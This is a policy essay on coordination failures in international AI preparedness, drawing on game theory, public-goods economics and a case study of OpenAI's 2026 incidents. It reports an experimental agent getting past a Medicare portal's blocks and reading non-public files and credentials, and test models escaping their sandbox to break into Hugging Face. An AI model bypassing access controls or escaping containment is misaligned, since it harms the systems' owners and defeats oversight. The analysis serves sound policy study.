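# Why international cooperation on AI preparedness is hard: coordination failures and the case of the United States

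## What AI preparedness is and why it involves other countries

AI preparedness is what governments and companies do in advance so that they can detect, limit and recover from serious harm caused by artificial intelligence. A country can do some of this alone, but much of it depends on other countries, because a few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the most capable AI systems, and a system running in one country can reach computers in almost any other. A breach of an Australian government website in June 2026 did little damage, but there is an unusually full record of how the government came to rely on a foreign company to learn what had happened on its own network.

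Early on 19 June, Australian time, an AI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. This one was an experimental internal model belonging to OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, and it lacked the full safeguards of the company's public products. Its task, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent got around the blocks and read non-public files as well as public ones.

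According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the portal holds aggregate statistics on healthcare use, not medical histories or individual claims, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, reported that the breach could be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, was angriest about how long OpenAI took to tell anyone.

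Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces the delay through almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, while searching old training records for similar events. In early September, Marles met technology executives in California, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026). On 10 September, OpenAI emailed a warning to the public tip-off address of Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Staff there did not notice the email until the next afternoon, and they confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's own AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived, and Albanese told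 the public on 24 September.

The email came 83 days after the breach. For up to 54 of those days, neither OpenAI nor the Australian government knew about the breach. OpenAI then knew for at least 29 days before it told Australia, and the news took another nine days to reach the centre of government. A legal duty to warn would have shortened the delay between OpenAI's discovery and the email, but only better monitoring, at the company or at the portal, could have led to an earlier discovery.

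Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had since learned that it is "better to inform even with partial information". According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. Early reports are often wrong, which is a reason to wait, but OpenAI's email was wrong even after four weeks of waiting. OpenAI wrote in it that it had found no evidence of access to credentials, the passwords and keys that open computer systems, but its public statement later that month listed credentials among what the model had retrieved.

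OpenAI was searching its records because of a more serious event in July. Models that it was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face on 20 July and went public on 21 July (Avcioglu, 2026, *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*). OpenAI warned Hugging Face much faster than it warned Australia, but Hugging Face already knew about the intrusion. It had announced one on 16 July (Metz, *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*), and it had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, according to Reuters (cited in Porcaro, 2026, *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous*).

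No international rule required OpenAI or the United States government to warn Australia, and American law imposed no clear duty to do so. CNA's *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* found no broad requirement for developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models before it causes concrete harm. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reported that OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that the decision to notify was theirs.

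### Prevention and preparedness

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so a frontier system of two years ago is an ordinary one now. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes serious harm or comes close to it, by accident or through misuse. Near misses matter here because, on the evidence so far, the Medicare breach was one.

Legal definitions tend to be narrower. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report "serious incidents" to the EU's AI Office, but it defines these by outcomes such as death, injury, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious damage to property. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, doubt that this definition covers even the Hugging Face attack. They add that no case of an AI system breaking out of its test environment has clearly met the definition in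 the relevant American state laws. A government that wants to learn from minor failures before a major one happens needs a broader definition than these laws provide.

Prevention aims to stop incidents from happening. After the Australian breach, OpenAI cut live internet access from the research environments concerned, so that models there can open only stored copies of web pages, and tightened other network restrictions. Preparedness covers what happens when such measures fail: who notices, who is told, who can shut the system down, and how the victim restores its services. Monitoring serves both purposes, because an alert may stop an intrusion before it does harm and also starts the response. OpenAI expanded its monitoring too, and says the current version would have caught the June activity and alerted staff at once.

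The division between prevention and preparation matters for international relations because the two involve different people. A developer can do most of the prevention itself, with oversight from its home government if that government chooses to provide it. Preparing for failures involves the people who may be harmed by them, and they may live under another government. By October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations around the world of incidents in which its agents took unintended actions.

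### Five tasks for countries acting together

Joint preparedness would involve five tasks, and the Medicare case touches all of them.

Shared risk assessment means that governments pool what they know about what frontier systems can do and how they might cause harm. That knowledge is now very uneven. The risk in June came from a company training an unreleased model with reduced safeguards and a live internet connection. A government across the Pacific had little means of observing this. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told The Straits Times that Australia had no federal oversight of AI models.

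Common testing means agreeing on how to measure dangerous abilities, so that one country can rely on another's results. The United States and Britain have arrangements for evaluating models before their public release. Singapore has signed an agreement with Anthropic on technical exchanges about evaluation and testing standards, but the agreement doesn't give it priority access to unreleased models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. Tests before release would have missed the model that entered the Medicare portal, because OpenAI never meant to release it. To be useful against such accidents, testing has to start while a model is still inside the company.

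Incident notification is the duty or practice of telling other governments about an AI incident that may affect them. It includes details such as which inbox the message should go to.

Joint response begins once the warning has arrived. The damaged computers may be in one country and the evidence in another. Australian investigators could examine the Medicare portal, but the records of what the agent had done, and which other systems it had accessed, belonged to OpenAI. The company was by then using about 7,000 specialised processors, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, to search some 50 petabytes of data for other incidents. Few governments could repeat that search even if they had the data. The Australian breach was over long before anyone noticed it, so the response was not urgent. If an agent were still active inside a hospital network or a power grid, the staff able to switch it off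 might be asleep in another time zone and have no obligation to respond.

The most ambitious task is agreeing on limits to AI development. Governments would commit to stopping developers in their territory from building or running certain systems, either entirely or until particular safeguards exist. A modest limit might forbid training hacking-capable models with live internet access, while a severe one might cap how capable systems may become or how quickly they may improve. Such limits are close to prevention, but they count as preparedness because they allow more time for the other four tasks. OpenAI imposed a limit on itself in September, when it paused training and evaluation involving tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in new safeguards. A company acting alone can keep to such a limit for a while, but its competitors have no duty to do the same.

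### Where frontier AI is

All five tasks depend on developers in a small number of countries. The companies that disclosed agents getting into outside systems during 2026 (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta) are all American. China has the other large group of leading developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 counted 40 notable AI models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese ones and three from Europe.

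Computing power is even more unevenly distributed. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) covers about 500 of the large machines that developers use to train and run AI. As of March 2025, the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in the dataset, China had about 15%, and all other countries had about 10%. Companies owned about 80% of it, up from 40% in 2019. These shares are rough, because the dataset covered perhaps 10 to 20% of the world's total and builders have added a great deal since. However, the gap between the United States and the third-ranked country is far too wide for that to matter.

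This concentration makes cooperation simpler in one way, because an arrangement that covered two countries and perhaps a dozen companies would cover most of the frontier. But an arrangement without the United States would miss most of it. Australia is a middle power, a country with significant diplomatic or economic influence but no company at the frontier, or only a minor one. Middle powers can secure their own websites and write their own laws, but they have little control over what happens inside a laboratory in San Francisco or Hangzhou.

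### Binding and voluntary agreements

A binding agreement creates duties for states under international law. A state that breaks one commits a legal wrong, and the other parties can demand an explanation or a remedy, though no world police force will enforce the demand. To regulate a company such as OpenAI, a treaty would have to require the United States to impose a rule on companies in its territory, usually by passing a law.

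A voluntary agreement, such as a declaration or a company's pledge, creates expectations but no legal duty. The leaders of Finland and Norway initiated a call for control of frontier models, which Australia, Singapore and more than 20 other countries backed on 21 September 2026. Backing it did not legally oblige them to do anything. Voluntary promises can still change behaviour, and governments can make them in weeks, whereas a treaty takes years. Their weakness is that the party making the promise usually sets the conditions. In October OpenAI promised Singapore that it would alert affected agencies immediately once it was confident that an incident had occurred, but it set no deadline. OpenAI had earlier kept Australia waiting because it wanted to be surer of the facts.

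National law lies between the two. Australia plans to introduce legislation in 2027 that would require AI companies to report such incidents and let a new regulator penalise them. The law would bind companies only as far as Australian jurisdiction reaches, and it would not help other countries. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a reporting law, and OpenAI says it ultimately favours common international standards. Company resistance is therefore a poor explanation for the lack of an international reporting rule.

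A better explanation is that preparedness is a collective action problem, in which all would gain if all contributed but each is tempted not to. Every country would be safer if every government made its developers search their records, disclose what they found and slow down where the findings were bad. A government that does this alone takes on the burden and the embarrassment, while the others get much of the added safety and their developers carry on as before. Every government can see this, so each has a reason to wait.

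That temptation is the first of several obstacles, and it raises the question of who will pay for protection that everyone shares. Leading countries also fear that a rival will pull ahead if they slow down first, and they have trouble checking whether that rival is keeping its word. Existing international agreements require little, and there are few channels for warning other countries. In the United States, the government resists international AI rules, and the legal and political system limits what it can promise. Countries that depend on American AI have limited ability to press for more. Governments may also put off serious cooperation until a disaster has happened.

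## Who pays for protection that everyone shares

When OpenAI tightened its safeguards after the Medicare breach, every website that its agents might have entered became a little safer, including those in countries whose governments had done nothing about AI. Economists call this kind of benefit a public good because nobody can keep others from enjoying it and one party's use does not leave less for the rest. A country gets the protection whether or not it helps pay for it, so it can free ride, which means enjoying a shared benefit without paying.

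In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the American economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued that large groups usually fail to act together to advance a common interest, even when every member is rational and they all agree on the goal. Social scientists had taken for granted that such groups would act. A producer who joins a campaign for government price supports pays the full cost of the subscription, but one subscription makes no noticeable difference to the outcome, and if the campaign succeeds, producers who never joined get the higher price too. Olson tested his argument on the state. Governments can draw on patriotism and a shared culture, and their citizens plainly need law and order, yet no major modern state has managed to support itself on voluntary contributions, and all of them collect taxes.

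As the economist Scott Barrett points out in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), there is no world government to supply global public goods or force countries to pay for them. An arrangement between countries therefore has to make joining and staying worthwhile for each member.

### Ten countries and one bill

Suppose that each of ten countries can pay 6 for a safety measure that produces benefits worth 10, spread equally across all ten. If all ten pay, each receives 10 for its 6 and is 4 better off. But a country that stays out while the other nine pay receives 9 without paying anything. A country gets back only 1 from its own payment. Paying therefore leaves it 5 worse off than not paying, whatever the others do, so none of them pays.

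Now suppose that one large country receives 7 of every 10 units of benefit and the other nine countries share the remaining 3. The large country pays, because it gets 7 units for the 6 it spends, and each of the others gets a third of a unit free. Olson derived the general rule that a member will probably provide the good alone if its share of the benefit exceeds the cost divided by the total benefit. Here the large country's share is 0.7 and the cost ratio is 0.6. Olson described the result, with some irony, as the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

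Most of the possible gain is still unrealized. Nine more payments of 6 would each create 10 in total benefit, but no small country will spend 6 to get back a third of a unit. The large country gains 7 whenever a small one contributes, so it could pay about 5.7 of the 6 to cover the small country's loss, and both would come out ahead. This is one reason Barrett thinks differences between countries can make public goods easier to supply.

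*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, suggests that leading states may provide some AI safety for their own reasons, whatever others do. The United States looks like the large country in this story, but its incentive to act depends on who receives the benefit. It has most of the world's AI computing power and a much smaller share of the people and computers that a runaway system could harm. Washington has good reason to pay for protecting American hospitals and power grids, and other countries can copy whatever works. It has less reason to adopt a rule that delays a powerful model, because American companies bear nearly all the cost and foreigners receive much of the safety.

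A company can also be in the large country's position. OpenAI paid for the search of its own records, presumably because its reputation was at stake, and the organisations it warned benefited for free. But Blomquist and colleagues caution that if AI safety becomes everyone's responsibility, the few developers and states with the power to provide it may find it easier to avoid blame.

### Three ways for contributions to add up

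Barrett uses the term "summation goods" for shared goods whose level depends on the total of everyone's contributions. Cuts in greenhouse gases are an example, since a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. Barrett distinguishes these from best-shot goods, whose level depends on the contributor who does the most, and weakest-link goods, whose level depends on the contributor who does the least.

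Shared risk assessment is roughly a summation good. Each government that studies AI incidents and publishes its findings adds something to what the others know. No single country's participation is essential, so most will probably do too little. One country's effort can even reduce another's. Once there are a fair number of published findings, an extra study adds less, and a government may decide to rely on other countries' research.

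Methods for evaluating AI systems are closer to a best-shot good. If one institute works out a reliable way to tell whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, no one else needs to reinvent it. Barrett's example is the polio vaccines, which a private American foundation paid for and health workers then used all over the world. A single country will often fund such a good if it has enough at stake. When the cost is too high for any one country, several can split it, as European governments did for the particle physics laboratory CERN.

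The drawback is that whoever pays decides what to work on. Barrett cites an estimate that in 2000 only 10% of the world's health research money went to the 90% of the disease burden that falls on the poorest people. AI tests developed in San Francisco or London might likewise miss failures that appear mainly in languages other than English, or in public services that neither the United States nor Britain has.

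Evaluation methods are also not a pure best-shot good, because using them takes scarce resources. Blomquist and colleagues note that one user can take computing power and skilled staff from another, or deny them to others altogether. They add that safety research is often hard to separate from research that makes AI more capable. A government may keep a good testing method secret because it reveals how to get a dangerous ability out of a model.

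Containment of dangerous models is closer to a weakest-link good. If a system can copy itself to outside computers or attack them, careful developers in nine countries offer little protection against a careless one in the tenth. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July escaped from a single company's test environment. Barrett's comparison is with smallpox, which remained a threat to every country as long as it survived in one, so all of them had to eliminate it.

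For AI, "every country" means every country with a developer able to build such a system. That list is short now, but it will grow as the cost of building a given system falls, or if copies of a dangerous model leak. The comparison with smallpox is imperfect because good defences elsewhere can limit the damage that an escaped model does. Limits on AI development pose much the same problem as containment if one system beyond the limit is enough to cause a disaster.

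When a weakest-link good is the eradication of a disease, the last country to eliminate it gets a large reward, because its effort completes the job and lets it stop vaccinating. Where that reward exceeds the cost, countries mainly need confidence that the others will do their part, and money for those that cannot afford it. International assistance for smallpox eradication came to about $98 million in all, and the benefits were worth about $1.35 billion a year. The United States alone gained about $150 million a year, so by Olson's rule it could have covered all of that assistance and come out ahead within a year. Yet in Barrett's account, voluntary contributions were miserly and the campaign nearly failed. Large benefits relative to costs make cooperation more likely, but somebody still has to organise it and ask for the money.

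### When nobody knows how much is enough

A government that wants to prevent an AI disaster also has to decide how much restraint is enough, and the evidence from climate research is discouraging. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) ran an experiment with 500 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany. Each group of ten students had to contribute enough poker chips to avoid a shared catastrophe.

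Each player started with €31 and could spend up to €11 of it on ten cheap chips at €0.10 each and ten expensive ones at €1 each. Every chip contributed earned every player €0.05. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, each player lost €15. Before contributing, players proposed a target for the group and pledged their own contributions. The others could see these announcements, but they were not binding.

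In one version, all the players knew that the threshold was 150 chips. If each had given 15 chips, at a cost of €6, each would have left with €32.50, compared with €16 if nobody had given anything. In the other versions, the threshold could lie anywhere within a range centered on 150, with every value equally likely, and a computer drew the actual number after the players had contributed.

| Threshold (chips) | Groups that made sure of avoiding catastrophe | Players who kept their pledge |
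|---|---|---|
| 150, known in advance | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10; the other six had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Success disappeared between the second and third rows, although the uncertainty had grown by only five chips on either side. One player's incentives explain why. Suppose the group is on course for complete safety and one player considers holding back an expensive chip, which would save €0.95, the chip's price less the €0.05 it would have earned. If the threshold lies between 145 and 155, the missing chip raises the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, an expected loss of €1.50, so the player does better to contribute. If the threshold lies between 140 and 160, the risk rises by only 5 points and the expected loss is €0.75, which is less than the €0.95 saved, so the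 player does better to hold back.

The two sides balance when the range is about 15.8 chips wide, or 15 divided by 0.95. In general, the threshold is X/(c − b), where X is each player's loss in a catastrophe, c is the cost of the last contribution and b is the contributor's own direct return from it. Below this threshold, contributing is the best reply to others who contribute, and the players have a problem of trust. Above it, they are in the same position as the ten equal countries.

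Uncertainty about the size of the loss matters much less. In an earlier experiment by the same two economists, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), players still cooperated when they did not know how bad the catastrophe would be. Only uncertainty about the threshold that would trigger it undermined cooperation.

These were one-off games, but real governments can learn as they go. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) therefore tested a ten-round game, played by 240 people in Australia in groups of six. If a group contributed less than a threshold amount, its players lost 90% of their remaining money. When players knew that the threshold was $120, nine in ten groups reached it. When they knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, three in ten groups contributed at least $120.

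Two further sets of groups started with the same wide range and received an unexpected warning halfway through. A warning that narrowed the range to between $84 and $156 hardly helped, with four groups in ten reaching $120. When the warning narrowed it to between $108 and $132, seven in ten reached $120, though with so few groups the improvement could be chance. Even then, only two groups in ten contributed the $132 ($22 per player) that would have made them completely safe.

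AI resembles the versions of the experiment in which groups failed. Nobody knows how capable a system has to be before existing containment stops working, and experts disagree about whether there is a single threshold. The students at least knew the range, the odds and the size of the loss, and they all had the same amount at stake. Governments have no agreed estimates of this kind for AI. Incidents like the one in July may narrow the uncertainty, but Hurlstone and colleagues' results suggest they would have to narrow it a great deal for cooperation to succeed.

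The result applies only partly to AI preparedness, for two reasons. First, the players could not punish free riders, but governments can restrict trade with them, as the treaty protecting the ozone layer does. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that uncertain thresholds call for such enforcement. Second, much of AI preparedness involves no threshold. A hospital that can restore its records within an hour is better off wherever the danger begins, and it gets most of the benefit itself. The experiments are therefore a better guide to containment and limits on development than to backups or emergency planning.

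### What company safety policies leave out

Three leading AI companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already set their own thresholds in documents known as Frontier AI Safety Policies. These name levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards a model must have once it reaches them. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) credits the policies with clear triggers, named decision-makers and commitments to withhold a model that lacks the required safeguards, but objects that nearly all of this concerns prevention inside one company. The policies contain little about what companies, governments and the operators of essential services should do together once prevention has failed.

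Mengesha lists some cases that the policies don't explicitly plan for. A cyberattack might disable the safety systems of a biological laboratory. A model might copy itself out of a company's control but be unable to improve itself, so nobody can tell how serious the situation is. In such a crisis, the people in charge would be discussing their options together for the first time.

Mengesha explains the gap as a public goods problem. Everyone who depends on a well-prepared system benefits from it, but the costs fall on whoever must slow development, restrict a product or keep staff on standby. Companies also have reasons to stay vague. Regulators can hold a company to a published promise to shut down a service under certain conditions, and a false alarm can be expensive.

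The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel would write scenarios, and a public authority would ask AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies to file plans for each one. Each organisation would state what would trigger action, what it would then do and what resources it had set aside. The authority would compare the plans, look for gaps and conflicts, and run exercises. Outsiders might see the scenarios but not the plans, because some plans would be useful to an attacker.

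This might have helped in the Medicare case. Planning for a scenario in which a company's agent enters a foreign government's network would have made OpenAI write down whom it would contact and how soon. If Services Australia had also filed a plan, someone might have noticed that the warning was going to a public tip-off address. But the plans, like a legal duty to warn, would not have revealed the breach any sooner.

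Mengesha supports the proposal with Barrett and Dannenberg's results, reasoning that cooperation collapses because people become unsure what others will do. But that uncertainty explains only part of what happened in Magdeburg. The players could read one another's pledges before contributing, and most still broke their own once the range reached 30 chips. Publishing plans would therefore do little to persuade a company or country to hold back when it gains by going ahead. The registry is better suited to emergencies, when most of those involved want to stop the incident but have difficulty knowing who will do what.

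Mengesha acknowledges that some organisations would still file impressive plans they had no intention of carrying out. The suggested remedies include bonds that a company would forfeit if it failed to act, and preference in government contracts for those with good plans. A national government can impose such terms on companies in its territory, but not on another government. Mengesha considers a global scheme unrealistic for now because states mistrust each other, and would start with national registries or pairs of friendly countries, using procedures similar enough to join up later. The smallest useful version needs only a set of scenarios, a reviewing body, regular exercises and some willing participants, and one government could pay for it alone.

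### Are few players and high stakes an advantage?

An optimist could reply that cooperating on AI should be easier than cooperating on climate change. Climate negotiations involve nearly 200 countries, while most frontier AI comes from two. If the worst fears about AI are right, the leading countries also have an enormous amount to lose.

Sound theory supports this. Olson expected small groups to do better than large ones, partly because everyone notices when a member stops contributing. Barrett adds that each of two countries can credibly threaten to abandon an agreement if the other cheats. In a large group, carrying out that threat would often hurt the other members, so they may prefer to continue without the cheat, as the remaining members of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change did after the United States stayed out. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* applies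 similar reasoning to large emitters. If China and the United States were each needed to avoid a known threshold, each would have a selfish reason to act once confident that enough others would.

Higher stakes also help, at least in theory. If each player in Magdeburg had stood to lose €30 instead of €15, the dividing line would have moved from 15.8 chips to about 31.6, and two of the three versions in which every group failed would have been winnable. The formula does not include the number of players, so in that model having fewer countries makes no difference unless each of them then has more to lose.

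But the formula also includes what a country gives up by contributing. As AI becomes more powerful, a country that holds back gives up more income and more military strength relative to its rivals. If this sacrifice and the loss from a catastrophe both double, the dividing line hardly moves.

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, goes much further and calculates that transformative AI is orders of magnitude harder to coordinate than climate change or nuclear weapons. The figure deserves little weight because it depends on Dasdan's judgments of how severe several obstacles are. The underlying comparison with arms control is more useful. Dasdan argues that civilian and military AI are hard to separate, compliance is hard to check, and no substitute offers the same advantages. These are reasons to expect difficulty with limits on AI development, which Dasdan treats as a choice between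 cooperating and defecting, but they apply less to cheaper forms of preparedness.

Having only a few leading countries therefore helps most when each can contribute without giving up much. The United States and China could each name an office to call about a runaway AI agent without falling behind. Holding back their most capable systems would be much harder, because each may value an advantage over the other more than the safety its own restraint would bring.

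## Why each leading country fears slowing down first

If the United States held back its most capable AI systems, China could use the pause to overtake it, and Chinese leaders can reason the same way about the United States. This reasoning combines two motives, the temptation to get ahead and the fear of being left behind. A small game with invented numbers helps separate them.

### A game for two countries

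Suppose that two countries each decide whether to restrain their AI developers or to race. If both restrain, each gets 3. If one races alone, it gets 5 and its restrained rival gets 1. If both race, each gets 2, because they spend heavily and neither gains a lead. If at least one country races, there is also a probability p of a catastrophe that lowers each country's payoff by 10, so each country's expected payoff is 10p lower.

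| What a country does | Before any catastrophe | If p = 0.1 | If p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrains, and so does its rival | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Races alone | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Restrains alone | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Races, and so does its rival | 2 | 1 | −1 |

At p = 0.1, a country whose rival restrains gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If the rival races, the country gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. Racing is better in both cases, so both countries race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by restraining. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

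At p = 0.3, a country that races alone gets a payoff of only 2, so it does better to restrain if its rival does. The game is now a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag if they all keep to their posts, but who may each run off after a hare. In this game, cooperating is the better choice only if the other player also cooperates.

The switch comes where racing alone is worth the same as mutual restraint, at 5 − 10p = 3, or p = 0.2. Above that point, each country does better to restrain if its rival does, but it still fears restraining alone. Let q be the probability that the rival restrains. At p = 0.3, restraint is worth 3q − 2(1 − q) on average and racing is worth 2q − (1 − q), so restraint is the better choice only if the rival is at least 50% likely to restrain. As the danger grows, this threshold falls to 25% at p = 0.5, but it would still be 11% even if racing made catastrophe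 certain.

Mutual racing is an equilibrium in both versions, meaning that neither country can do better by changing course alone. A country that stops while its rival races lowers its own payoff by 1 without making anybody safer. This depends on the assumption that a second racer adds no danger. If a second racer raised the risk by more than 10 percentage points, a country would do better to stop even if its rival kept racing.

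*Racing to Ruin* (2026) reaches a related result for competing companies. When the danger continues after a company stops advancing, only a risk that grows with each advance ends the race. A constant risk does not, even if it is severe, and a higher constant risk prolongs the race because companies that already live with it have less of a future to protect. A government therefore has to believe that its own racing adds to the danger, not just that AI is dangerous, before it will hold back.

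The two governments also need to agree roughly on the odds. If one puts p at 0.1 and the other at 0.3, the first will race whatever the second does. The second will expect this and race as well.

Published models start from different versions of the game. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth but the two countries end up sabotaging each other. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. It assumes racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. At that risk, the loss in the game above would have to exceed about 13.3, rather than 10, before restraint became the best reply to restraint.

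### How competitors trade away safety

Developers usually decide how much testing to do and how long to wait before the next step, and rarely choose between complete restraint and none. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that decision for a race to build the first transformative AI.

Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, since precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

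Armstrong and colleagues then look for the equilibrium, in which each team's safety level s is its best reply to the others'. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, every team chooses s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Safety falls as enmity (e) or the number of teams (n) rises, and it increases with μ because teams gain less by cutting corners when skill matters more. The table applies their formulas for three states of knowledge to a race with μ = 2 and e = 1.

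| What the teams know | Risk of disaster, two teams | Risk of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous because teams can tell when cutting corners would help them win. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak. When all capabilities are public, the leader takes risks if the runner-up is close, even if both teams are strong. The leader's safety level is then its lead divided by the level of enmity between teams, so at the maximum enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead runs a 70% risk of disaster.

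Extra teams usually add to the danger, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, a larger field makes it less likely that a weak, reckless team will win. In the two-team race, halving enmity to 0.5 cuts the risk from 33% to 19% when teams know only their own capability, and from 42% to 23% when they also know each other's. Armstrong and colleagues therefore favour mergers, joint projects and efforts to build trust.

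A weakness of their model is that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability exp(mk₁)/(exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)), where m is called the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when m is 1, 73% when m is 10 and over 99% when m is 50. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one.

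More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety then greatly raises the chance of winning. Decisiveness also changes the effect of information. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' worked example, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness, m, is above about 6. Below that, public knowledge is safer, because a state that can see it is far behind has little reason to take risks.

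Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for one ranged from a pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. As the estimates narrowed, the Americans grew secretive and spent heavily. They went ahead with the first test although the physicist Edward Teller and some colleagues still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, which their calculations had shown to be improbable. The case fits the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues had to infer decisiveness from how confident people sounded at the time.

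Frontier AI probably resembles the later, more decisive stage, because developers are improving a kind of system they already know how to build. They also advertise their capabilities through product releases and test scores. If the comparison holds, news that a rival is close behind could do harm. But these race models concern only information about who is ahead, so they give no reason to hide an AI incident or a method for preventing one.

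Emery-Xu and colleagues also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. When the loser's experiments are dangerous too, each state benefits less from its own caution and invests less in it. This version suits AI better, because a developer can have an accident like the Hugging Face intrusion without being in the lead.

### The security dilemma

A race can begin even if neither country wants to dominate the other. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis described how a state that arms for its own protection can make its neighbours less secure. The neighbours arm in response, and the first state may end up no safer. Jervis argued that this security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and other states cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

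The American missile programme shows how fear of falling behind can speed up a buildup even when the fear is mistaken. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He meant to discourage the Americans, but he persuaded them to build faster. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. As Emery-Xu and colleagues recount, by the time the United States discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000.

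AI does badly on Jervis's test because its offensive and defensive uses are hard to tell apart. In a paper on arms control in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, like Dasdan, find military and civilian AI hard to separate, because the two often work identically. A model that finds flaws in software can help a country repair its own networks or break into someone else's, and a rival looking at the model from outside can't tell which use its owner intends.

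It is less clear whether AI favours attackers. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that some analysts fear it will, by making new biological weapons easier to invent or missile submarines easier to find, while others expect countermeasures to keep up. A government may act on the fear before anyone knows which side is right. Mazarr warns in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that a great power might expect to be subjugated if it thought its rival was about to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Great powers facing such threats have sometimes started preventive wars.

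### What people do when they play out a race

Role-play exercises give some idea of how officials might reason under this pressure. RAND, an American research organisation, has run a series on crises involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Girven describes 52 two-hour runs over about a year, each using one of nine scenarios. They totalled more than 1,400 player hours, or roughly 13 players a run.

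*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots, in which players advised the American president. They first learned from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had approved a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the next turn, a leading American company announced that it had crossed a threshold it regarded as AGI and asked the government for support.

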